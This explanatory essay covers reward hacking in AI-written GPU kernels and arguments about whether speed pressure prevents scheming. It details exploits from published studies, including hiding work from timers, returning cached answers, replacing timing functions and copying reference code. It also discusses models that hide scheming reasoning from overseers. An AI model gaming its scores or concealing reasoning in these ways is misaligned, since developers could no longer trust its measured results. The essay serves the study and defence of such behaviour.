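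### Fooling the timer and the check

Most AI models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. The small programs that run on GPUs are called kernels. Making kernels faster takes skill and time, so developers would like language models to do it. A common test of this ability is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program written with PyTorch, a widely used software library, and asks for a faster program with the same outputs. The speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.

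This score depends on a timer and a correctness check, both imperfect. The timer measures only the activity it was set up to measure. The check compares outputs on a limited number of inputs and has to tolerate small differences, because two correct programs may round differently.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on these tasks with the speedup as its reward. A GPU can work through several queues of operations at once, but KernelBench timed only the main queue. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to an extra queue, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still calculating. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although these programs were no faster than before. After the researchers closed this and other loopholes, the average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold. Fooling the timer therefore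 brought a much larger reward than a typical real improvement.

The model found other exploits. Some programs reduced the size of the problem. Some returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. Others stored their answers and returned them when a new input arrived at the same memory address. The stored answer belonged to a different input, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass.

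Stored answers produced even larger speedup figures in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a team of AI agents wrote and improved three kernels. The test ran each program repeatedly on the same inputs. In early runs on one kernel, the agents' program calculated the answer once and then returned it from memory, for apparent speedups of more than 1,000 times. The final version of that kernel calculates its answer every time and is about 93 times as fast as the reference.

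A huge speedup can also be genuine. The same team reports what appears to be a legitimate 1,101-fold speedup on a different kernel, which picks the 2,048 most relevant entries from a list. If the list has 2,048 entries or fewer, the program keeps them all and skips the scoring, which the reference program still does. One of the CUDA-L1 programs became 64 times as fast by skipping most of a matrix multiplication, which was unnecessary because one matrix was zero everywhere except on its diagonal.

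The largest count of exploits comes from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with fewer digits than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
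| Moving work to a queue the timer didn't cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored answers | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

These agents submitted programs, saw the results and tried again, without a reinforcement learning run. Each new round of agents could build on the valid programs from the last. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described similar behaviour in June 2025. When it asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program, o3 searched the running software for the answer the scoring code had already worked out, returned that answer, and disabled a step the timer relied on.

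Some of these results may be accidents. In one SOL-ExecBench case, the program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later, but the recording left out the main calculation. The first run did the calculation and left the right answer in memory, and the timed runs skipped it. An ordinary programming error could have the same effect and earn the same score.

### Why a model learns the hack

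Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, explain how such behaviour can take hold during training. They scored each correct program at

0.3 + speedup,

and each incorrect one at 0. In early experiments, a small model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Sometimes it wrote a faulty kernel and added an instruction to run the reference if the kernel failed. A copy is correct and exactly as fast as the original, so it scores 1.3.

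Baronio and colleagues argue that this happens when the task is too hard for the model. If all its legitimate attempts fail, the hacked program is probably the only one with a positive reward, and the group method magnifies the difference. Suppose 15 of a group's 16 rollouts fail and one copies the reference. The average score is 0.08, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the copy an advantage of 3.87. It would have the same advantage if it scored 0.1 or 1,000, because all the variation in the group comes from that one rollout.

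With a more capable model, the same copy can score below average, in which case training makes it less likely. For example, if 12 of the 16 rollouts are genuine programs with a speedup of 1.5, three fail and one is the copy, the average score is 1.43, which is higher than the copy's score.

The model doesn't have to fail every time for copying to pay, however. An honest program that is correct but runs at half the speed of the reference scores only 0.8. In general, if an honest attempt is correct with probability p and has speedup s, it beats copying on average only when

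p × (0.3 + s) > 1.3.

A model that is right half the time would need an average speedup of more than 2.3 on its correct programs.

The main remedy was to start from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but this didn't stop the hacking completely. When a task required several operations combined in one kernel, the model combined the simple ones and used PyTorch for the most computationally intensive one. Baronio and colleagues then gave a score of zero to any program that used PyTorch's own operations. In the final tests, with many attempts per task, the trained model solved 82% of the tasks, up from 56% before training, and its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10.

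Failure to write working programs probably doesn't fully explain the timing hack in CUDA-L1. Li and colleagues first trained their model only to write programs that worked, and it had them for 247 of the 250 tasks before they began rewarding speed. The hack seems to have spread because it scored higher than honest solutions. A stronger model would not remove that incentive, and might find the gap in the timer sooner.

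### Is the speed reward to blame?

Copying the reference would be rewarded even if speed didn't count. Suppose every correct program scores 1 and every incorrect one 0. In a group with 15 failures and one copy, the copy still has an advantage of 3.87. The speed reward does strengthen the incentive to copy for a model that can write correct but slow programs. Such a program ties with the copy when only correctness counts, whereas under Kevin's formula it might score 0.8 to the copy's 1.3.

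*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists six hacks, none of which interferes with the timer. In most of them, PyTorch does the computation and the program only appears to contain a useful kernel. Some programs call the standard PyTorch operation directly. Others pass the result through a kernel that copies it, or one that adds zero to every number. Some run a kernel and ignore its output, put the kernel in a branch that never runs, or define it and never call it. An extra kernel that adds zeros makes the program slower, if anything. These programs exploit the difficulty of checking that the model has written a useful kernel.

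Baronio and colleagues saw a related problem when they gave partial credit for programs that merely compiled, meaning that they could be translated into machine code. The model began to write programs that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clearer case in 2025, in which a model was rewarded for passing tests on programming tasks. It learned to make the program exit early, before all the tests had run, with a signal that the scoring software counted as success.

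The four most common exploits in SOL-ExecBench, which account for 560 of the 589 rejections, would gain the agent nothing if the score ignored time. A speed reward gives the agent a second measurement to manipulate, often with no upper limit on the reward for doing so. It also gives the agent a reason to return stored answers instead of calculating them.

Access to the scoring code may matter as much as what the score measures. METR found that o3 hacked about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, only some of which were timed, and fewer than 1% on a broader set. METR suggested this might be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set, but the tasks also differed in other ways. As with shortcuts, isolating the effect of speed would require training a second model on the same tasks without the speed reward.

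### How well the defences work

All the kernel scores described so far give wrong answers no credit, or are meant to, but the hacks still earned credit. A correctness gate is still necessary, because without one the fastest program is one that does nothing. Gates can also be much stricter than they often are. Li and colleagues tested each program on 1,000 random inputs because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench ran the reference first, then let the new program reuse the memory that held the reference's answer. A program could calculate part of the output and still pass, because the rest was already there. They fixed this by running the new program first. But a correctness gate can't catch a program that gives the right answer and hides how long it took.

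Another defence is to limit the reward for speed. Tehrani and colleagues scored a correct program at

σ(speedup − 0.8),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Arora and Zanette's length penalty. (They write it as 1 + speedup − 1.8.) The table compares this with Kevin's formula.

| Measured speedup | Kevin's formula | GPT-5 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 18.3 | 1.00 |
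| 1,000 | 1,000.3 | 1.00 |

With the cap, an undetected hack can still outscore an honest program, but an imperfect auditor becomes much more useful. Suppose an honest program always achieves a speedup of 2, a hack shows a speedup of 18, and a hack that the auditor catches scores zero. Under Kevin's formula, the hack scores higher on average unless the auditor catches more than 87% of attempts. Under the capped formula, that threshold is only 23%. If the hack shows a speedup of 1,000, the first threshold rises to 99.8% and the second stays at 23%.

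A cap also protects the honest programs in the same group as a hack. Suppose 15 honest programs score between 1.3 and 2.3 under Kevin's formula, evenly spread, and one hack scores 18.3. The group's average is 2.83, so even the best honest program is below average, and training discourages all of them. A faulty time measurement would do the same damage. Presumably for this reason, *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to write kernels for AMD's GPUs, bounded its speed reward to stop timing outliers from dominating what the model learned.

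Li and colleagues instead limited the normalised reward to within 1.5 standard deviations of the average. If one program in a group of 16 hacks the reward and the other 15 score the same, this cuts the hack's advantage from 3.87 to 1.5. But they describe normalising within the group as a further step, and if that comes after the limit, the advantage returns to 3.87. The limit works better when the scores of the programs that don't hack are spread out.

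But a cap also weakens the reward for large, real speedups. Under the GPT-5 formula, the genuine 64-fold speedup earns almost no more than a 10-fold one. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems GPT-5 solved correctly in one attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%, but raised the average speed of its correct programs only from 0.73 to 0.81 times that of PyTorch's compiler. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the small gain in speed to the mild speed reward and to the trained model solving more hard problems, on which speedups are harder to get.

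Lin and colleagues found a less arbitrary place for the cap. They estimate the shortest time the hardware could need for each problem, from the number of calculations and the amount of data to move. If L is this limit, B the time of a good existing program and T the time of the new one, a correct program scores

(B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L)).

If the estimated minimum running time is 50 microseconds and an existing program takes 100, a new program scores 0.5 at 100 microseconds, 0.67 at 75 and 1 at 50. A measured time below 50 triggers an inspection, because either the estimate or the measurement must be wrong. This check would miss a hack with a measured time of 60 microseconds. It might also flag a legitimate program, since the estimate uses only the size of the data and so ignores savings that depend on its values.

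Better timing removes the known exploits one by one. Li and colleagues made the timer wait for every queue. Lin and colleagues give each timed run fresh copies of its inputs at new memory addresses, so a program can't recognise them by location, and check that the timing functions haven't been replaced. Repeating a measurement is less useful. When a program's speedup is above 3, Li and colleagues rerun it on a second GPU. This catches random errors, but a program that exploits a flaw in the timer will do so on both machines.

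Li and colleagues say that researchers can't anticipate these exploits and discover them only during training, so researchers also need to inspect the programs. Automatic code analysis takes little compute but is shallow. Tehrani and colleagues check that the program can reach at least one kernel from its starting point. This catches a kernel that the program never calls, but not one that adds zeros. For the rest, they use a second language model as a judge. Li and colleagues use a similar judge to examine any sudden jump in reward, and it is given the three most similar hacks from a growing database. Some SOL-ExecBench submissions got past source-code inspection by including ready-made machine code disguised as text. Lin and colleagues have a person review every program that could become a new baseline.

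Luo and colleagues added rules against stored answers to every agent's instructions, and consider this necessary for honest results. Li and colleagues found that instructions alone were not enough to prevent the timing exploit. These findings are compatible because Luo's agents weren't being trained on the score. If the score doesn't enforce an instruction during training, the hack earns as much reward as before.

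Strict rules also exclude some programs that don't cheat. SOL-ExecBench now forbids extra queues, although they have legitimate uses. Baronio and colleagues give zero to any program that contains the words "try" or "except", which programmers normally use to handle errors. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for a benchmark.

### Telling the three outcomes apart

We can sort most examples with two questions. If the designer could see everything the agent did on the scored cases, would they accept what it gave up for the time it saved? And does the result still give the right answer and save time on cases the score doesn't cover?

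| Strategy | Acceptable on scored cases? | Holds on unscored cases? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop improving a kernel once it is fast enough | yes | yes | satisficing |
| Skip the scoring when the whole list will be kept | yes | yes | efficiency with nothing given up |
| Handle only the input sizes in the test | yes | no | shortcut |
| Copy the reference program | no | yes | reward hacking |
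| Hide work from the timer | no | no | reward hacking |

Testing on new cases isn't enough to catch the copied program, because it gives the right answer on every input. The copy is still no use to the designer, who already had that program.

The answer to the first question depends on the designer's purpose, so it can differ for the same technique. A company that receives the same request a thousand times a day may want a program that stores its answers. Luo and colleagues allow for this by requiring agents that claim a legitimate use for a stored answer to report the speed with and without it.

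A "no" to the first question can also mean that the exchange rate between speed and quality is wrong, as with the robot that hurries past the stairs when nobody needs the mail early. The formal definition groups this robot with the program that hides its work, but fixing the robot requires a smaller penalty for slowness, while fixing the program requires a better timer.

Reduced precision, the most common reason for rejection in SOL-ExecBench, can be any of the three. GPUs often calculate faster with 16-bit numbers, which hold about three significant digits, than with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven. If a neural network works just as well with three digits on all the inputs it will receive, using 16 bits is satisficing. Lin and colleagues accept this on some problems if the inputs and outputs have the same number format and the results stay within tight tolerances.

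Suppose a program adds up a long list of ones and keeps its running total in 16-bit floating point. It gets the right answer for a list of 1,000. But above 2,048, this format can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and the total for a list of 10,000 stops there. If the tests use only short lists, the designer would have no complaint about the scored cases, and the program is a shortcut.

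Using lower precision is reward hacking when the test is meant to measure how fast a GPU can do the calculation in 32 bits. A program that calculates in 16 bits and converts the result to 32 at the end has the right output format and may pass the check on every input, but it has done an easier calculation than the one being timed. The 259 programs that SOL-ExecBench rejected for this were reward hacking, at least by the benchmark's own rules, though a user who needed only three digits might have been happy with some of them. Without them, the share of rejected submissions would be 8.1% instead of 14.5%.

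## Does speed pressure favour simple habits over hidden planning?

Two programs can behave identically in every test but work differently inside. One delivery robot may follow a stored rule, such as "put on the pads and go the short way". Another may compare all the routes on every trip and pick the one that best serves some goal. If the building changes, the first robot may get stuck, while the second makes a new plan. But the second robot's goal may not be the one its designer intended. Planning takes time, so some researchers hope that speed pressure will discourage models from planning towards hidden goals.

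### Stored rules and learned optimizers

The hope goes back to a hypothesis in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a model's parameters. If the trained model also searches this way, it is a learned optimizer, which they call a "mesa-optimizer". A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

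A learned optimizer's objective can differ from the score. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and earns a reward for reaching a door. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, since both earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that looks for red things will skilfully find its way to those objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to work out when training would produce a learned optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Training can do P bits in total, and there are N different situations that each need their own policy. If the finished model does x bits of searching in each situation, building that ability uses up f(x) bits of training. Training spreads the rest over the N situations, so each one gets

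(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x.

Suppose each bit of search ability takes 20 bits of training to build. Searching is then worthwhile if there are more than 20 situations. To add speed pressure, we subtract c for every bit of search the model does when it runs. The threshold becomes 20 ÷ (1 − c), which is 40 situations at c = 0.5. If c is 1 or more, searching is never worthwhile, and training produces only stored rules.

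A time penalty favours working out useful rules during training, so that the model doesn't have to search when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short programs to favour search instead. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training on that single maze could produce a model that solves them all. They admit that their formula rests on questionable simplifications, and they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

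### The speed prior

A prior assigns each explanation a weight according to how plausible it is before any data arrive. Ray Solomonoff's prior, the best-known one over programs, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes an alternative, the speed prior, which is based on the fastest way of computing something instead of the shortest. He argues that if a machine with limited resources produced the data, results that take a long time to compute should be rare. He therefore limits the total probability of all results that no program can compute within time t to at most a constant divided by t.

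Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give a variant with a simple formula:

weight of a program = 2^(−length) ÷ running time.

Doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit of length does. We can therefore combine length and time into a single penalty, length + log₂(running time).

Suppose a robot has a map of its building and must decide which of four directions to take. There are 50,000 combinations of position and destination. A lookup table stores the right direction for each combination, using two bits each time. A heuristic follows the main corridor, with a short list of exceptions. A search explores the map again for every decision. All three give the right answer in this building. The lengths and times for the heuristic and the search are invented.

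| Method | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂(steps) | Length + 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100,000 | 10 | 100,003 | 100,000 |
| Heuristic | 1,000 | 100 | 1,007 | 1,001 |
| Search | 300 | 1,000,000 | 320 | 10,300 |

The search scores best under a preference for short programs, the table under a preference for speed alone, and the heuristic under a penalty of 0.01 bits per step. Filan and colleagues' formula also favours the search. The search takes 10,000 times as long as the heuristic, but that adds only about 13 bits. Schmidhuber's original version favours the search even more strongly because, as Filan and colleagues show, it counts each bit of length twice.

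The formal speed prior is therefore a mild form of speed pressure. It was meant for predicting long sequences of data, where slow programs eventually lose almost all their weight. In AI safety, "speed prior" usually means a broader family of preferences, many of which penalize time more heavily. The hypothesis about stored rules depends on one of these stronger versions.

### The case that speed discourages scheming

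A model is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to pursue another goal later. A learned optimizer can have the wrong goal without scheming, like the agent that looks for red things. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and learned long real-world tasks through the usual training methods.

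The argument that speed pressure makes scheming less likely has three premises:

1. Scheming requires reasoning that the task itself does not.
2. Training penalizes this extra reasoning.
3. The penalty outweighs whatever else favours scheming.

An anonymous post from April 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, illustrates this with three programs. The honest program stores a procedure for working out what the current task rewards, and pursues that. The slow schemer stores only a very simple goal of its own. In every episode, it has to work out that it should please its trainers for now, and then how. The fast schemer stores both goals and checks whether training is over, for example by looking for the factors of a famous number that nobody has yet factored.

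To replace the post's symbols with example numbers, suppose the parts all three programs share take up 1,000 bits, the procedure for finding out what the task rewards takes 200, and the simple goal takes 20. The slow schemer also needs 30 bits to connect its goal to the current task, and the fast schemer needs 30 for its check.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,200 | 100,000 |
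| Slow schemer | 1,050 | 105,000 |
| Fast schemer | 1,250 | 100,010 |

The fast schemer is both longer and slower than the honest program, so it loses however length is weighed against time. The slow schemer is 150 bits shorter than the honest program but takes 5,000 more steps, so the honest program wins if the penalty per step is more than 0.03 bits. Under Filan and colleagues' formula, the penalty for the extra 5% of running time is only 0.07 bits, so the slow schemer wins easily.

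Even when the honest program wins, its goal may be wrong. The goal matches the reward in training, but outside training it may differ from what the designer intended, as with the red doors. So the argument, if it works, rules out scheming but not every kind of misplaced goal.

### How much extra reasoning does scheming take?

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning that hidden planning can involve. The model has to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to check whether the time has come to act. It may also work against its overseers in the meantime, for instance by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and then have to cover its tracks.

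One objection to the first premise is that all this may be easy for a capable model. Carlsmith finds that plausible for the initial decision, but less so for the checks. He compares the model to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state, where the police keep setting traps and control much of the information the planner receives. A model that checks too little may get caught, while one that checks too much has less capacity left for its task. The designers can also make the checks harder by setting more convincing traps.

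Memory makes the objection stronger. If the slow schemer can keep notes from one episode to the next, it can spend 5,000 steps on its reasoning once and reuse the conclusion in 1,000 episodes, an average of five steps each. The anonymous post concedes that there may be no effective speed pressure in this case, and recommends avoiding such memory. A model without notes could store the conclusion "do well in training" in its parameters, but that takes up space, which reduces the slow schemer's advantage in length. Carlsmith adds that once this stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might remove the hidden goal that led to it.

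A commenter on the post questioned whether a real model has a general planning part that works with any goal. If planning and goals can't be separated, a trained model may look nothing like these three programs. The author replied that a goal made of many heuristics would take up even more space, which would count against storing a second one.

### Does training penalize it?

The second premise has a more basic problem. An ordinary neural network passes every input through the same layers, which takes the same time whether the computation serves the task, a scheme or nothing useful. Training that scores only whether answers are correct does not measure how the network uses that time.

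The usual reply is that capacity used for scheming isn't available for the task. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If the model spends at least ten steps deciding to behave well before it starts on its task, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. This might cause a mistake and lower the reward on a question that needs all 10,000 steps, but it makes no difference on one that needs 3,000. The network may also be able to do both kinds of reasoning in parallel, so that scheming doesn't delay the answer.

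Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, therefore distinguishes a limit on the computation a model can use from a penalty on the average computation it does use. The limit affects scheming only on the hardest questions, while the penalty affects it on every question, because the ten extra steps scheming takes always add to the average.

One way to penalize average computation is to reward the network for answering from an earlier layer. Another is to let it run several times on the same question, with each run building on the last, and penalize the number of runs. Both methods make unwritten computation measurable during training. Colognese points out that a model that is already scheming might get around the first method by delaying an essential part of the task until a late layer, which would give it more time to compute.

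### Written and unwritten reasoning

Training reasoning models with length penalties brings back a kind of time pressure, because every extra token lowers the reward. If a model has to write down its scheming, training penalizes the scheming directly. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group are correct and equally long, except that eight contain an extra 50 tokens about a hidden goal. When the group method divides by the standard deviation, the eight shorter rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones get −1, however small the weight on length. The second premise holds very well in this case.

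But the penalty doesn't count what the network computes without writing it down. Every token takes a full pass through the network, and by Carlsmith's figures, one pass has enough computation for about 1,000 ten-step decisions. A schemer that reasons without writing produces no more text than an honest model and gets the same reward. The penalty therefore favours silent schemers over those that write their plans down, and in the worst case it removes the written evidence of scheming without stopping the scheming itself.

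Long plans are harder to hide. A plan of 50,000 steps, each depending on the one before, doesn't fit into one pass that allows only 10,000. A standard language model can continue such a chain only by writing a token and reading it back, so it needs at least five passes and has to carry its intermediate results in the text. It could perhaps disguise those results as ordinary reasoning about the task, but a length penalty leaves it fewer tokens for doing so and fewer passes overall.

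Token penalties therefore support the second premise for reasoning that needs to be written, but not for a quick decision to play along. How much this helps depends on which kind of reasoning scheming needs. If Carlsmith is right that checking for traps is the hard part, a length penalty could make it harder. However, he also suggests making models plan in text that people can read, and a strong length penalty works against this because a model may stop writing down work that no longer fits (see the earlier discussion of Kaufmann and colleagues' prediction).

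### What the penalty has to outweigh

The main advantage people attribute to scheming is that it allows a simpler goal. Nearly any goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well for now, so training might settle on one that is very easy to represent. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague, but Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm.

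Carlsmith estimates how large this advantage could be. Representing a concept such as honesty might take a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, which he considers a generous estimate for the schemer. The decision to behave well takes 0.1% of the computation. Training would therefore favour the simpler goal only if saving a given percentage of parameters mattered over 1,000 times as much as saving the same percentage of computation. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect that, so he thinks scheming probably loses more through slowness than it gains through simplicity.

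Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and thinks other factors could easily outweigh both effects. How much space the model gets for written reasoning, or when developers stop training, might matter far more than 0.1% of the computation. The speed argument also addresses only one of the reasons to expect scheming. Carlsmith gives more weight to another, which is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme and earn a high reward.

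To compare storage with computation, the anonymous post asks whether it takes fewer resources to store a fact or to work it out again each time. Its author suspects that storing usually takes fewer, because finding a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates first. Chess programs offer some support for this, since their programmers have kept finding better heuristics, and making up for a few years of that work would take an exponential increase in computing power. But those heuristics took programmers years to find, whereas a capable model might work out almost immediately that its trainers want polite answers.

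### Speed against generality

If the existing penalty is too weak, a designer could strengthen it. In the example with three programs, a penalty of 0.03 bits per step is enough to make the slow schemer lose. But the honest program also plans, and the penalty on its 100,000 steps is 3,000 bits. A collection of stored rules that did equally well in training could be more than three times as long as the honest program and still replace it. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this. The penalty removes hidden planning by removing most planning, including the kind that would help the robot when somebody closes a corridor.

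Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A program has to predict how balls bounce in a box, and in the training data each ball only hits its neighbours. With 100 balls, checking every pair for collisions takes 4,950 comparisons. If each ball has six neighbours, checking only those takes 300. The faster program is right throughout training but fails once the balls mix. This is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. With stronger speed pressure, the program becomes a lookup table of the training data.

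More varied training helps, as with other shortcuts, and so does combining speed with a preference for short programs. Filan and colleagues prove that their speed prior can learn any sequence that an efficient program generates, with the number of errors growing only logarithmically with the sequence's length. But the same formula favoured the slow schemer. The speed penalty must be strong enough to discourage scheming but weak enough to leave general methods in place, and *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that nobody knows how to find that setting.

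Hubinger also cites evidence from real networks. As researchers enlarge a network, its errors on new data often fall, then rise to a peak at about the size where it can just fit its training data, then fall again. If a smaller network counts as a faster one, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one at that peak. But he adds that the number of layers may be a better measure of speed than total size. Networks with quite different ratios of depth to width perform about equally well, so a designer could penalize depth without losing much performance.

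### Could the fastest program be a schemer?

Hubinger's minimal-circuits argument challenges the intuition that the fastest program for a task, having no unnecessary steps, couldn't scheme. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations, and the minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that performs well enough.

1. Some sets of tasks are so varied that the most economical solution is to learn each task as it comes. An example is "classify this picture, given these labelled pictures". The minimal circuit for the whole set then contains a learning procedure, which finds a second program and runs it.
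2. The quickest learning procedure finds programs that are easy to find, and these are likely to be simple ones rather than fast ones.
3. If the simple program that it finds for one of the tasks is a schemer, the minimal circuit runs that schemer.
4. We can combine the whole set into one large task that begins by picking a small task at random. The same circuit is minimal for this large task, so the minimal circuit for a single task can be deceptive.

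The second step is the important one, and running times illustrate it. Suppose a simple program takes 1,000 steps to find and 500 steps per question to run, while a fast program takes 100,000 steps to find and 50 per question to run. If the task has fewer than 220 questions, finding and running the simple program takes less total time. The time saved on the search is then greater than the extra time spent running the slow program, which has room for extra reasoning.

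When there are only a few tasks, a program with a good policy built in for each would be faster than one that has to learn. Built-in policies take up space in the circuit, though, so with enough tasks a single learning procedure becomes smaller. A better objection to the argument is that its third step assumes that learning produces a schemer on at least one task. The argument shows that the safety of a fast program depends on the safety of whatever it learns, but not that either is unsafe. The anonymous author doesn't fully accept the proof, and Colognese thinks the problem is unlikely to arise. Hubinger still expects more speed pressure to make models safer on the whole, though he doubts it would be enough by itself.

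All these arguments compare finished programs and leave out how training reaches them. A model might pick up a bad goal before it understands that it is in training, then start to protect that goal once it understands this. The anonymous post sets this possibility aside. Speed pressure might still gradually remove the goal later, but the model would then have a reason to resist.

### How to test the argument

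The arguments on both sides are mostly theoretical. The length-penalty experiments described earlier measured accuracy, omitted work and the quality of explanations. They did not start with models known to have a hidden goal, so they can't show whether the penalty would have weakened one.

An experimenter could plant such a goal, for instance by teaching a model to write flawed code whenever it calculates from details in the prompt that nobody will check the code. She could then train copies on ordinary tasks for the same number of steps, one without speed pressure, one with a length penalty and one with a reward for answering from an earlier layer. If the speed argument is right, the flawed code should disappear sooner under speed pressure, and soonest when the calculation is long. If the length penalty only hides the reasoning, the model will stop mentioning the calculation but keep writing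 flawed code.

The experimenter would also have to check that each copy can still do equally long calculations for harmless purposes, since a model that can no longer plan at all would pass the test too. The experiment would show only whether speed pressure removes a scheme that somebody put there. It is harder to test whether speed pressure prevents training from producing a scheme, because she would first need a training process that produces schemers without her help.
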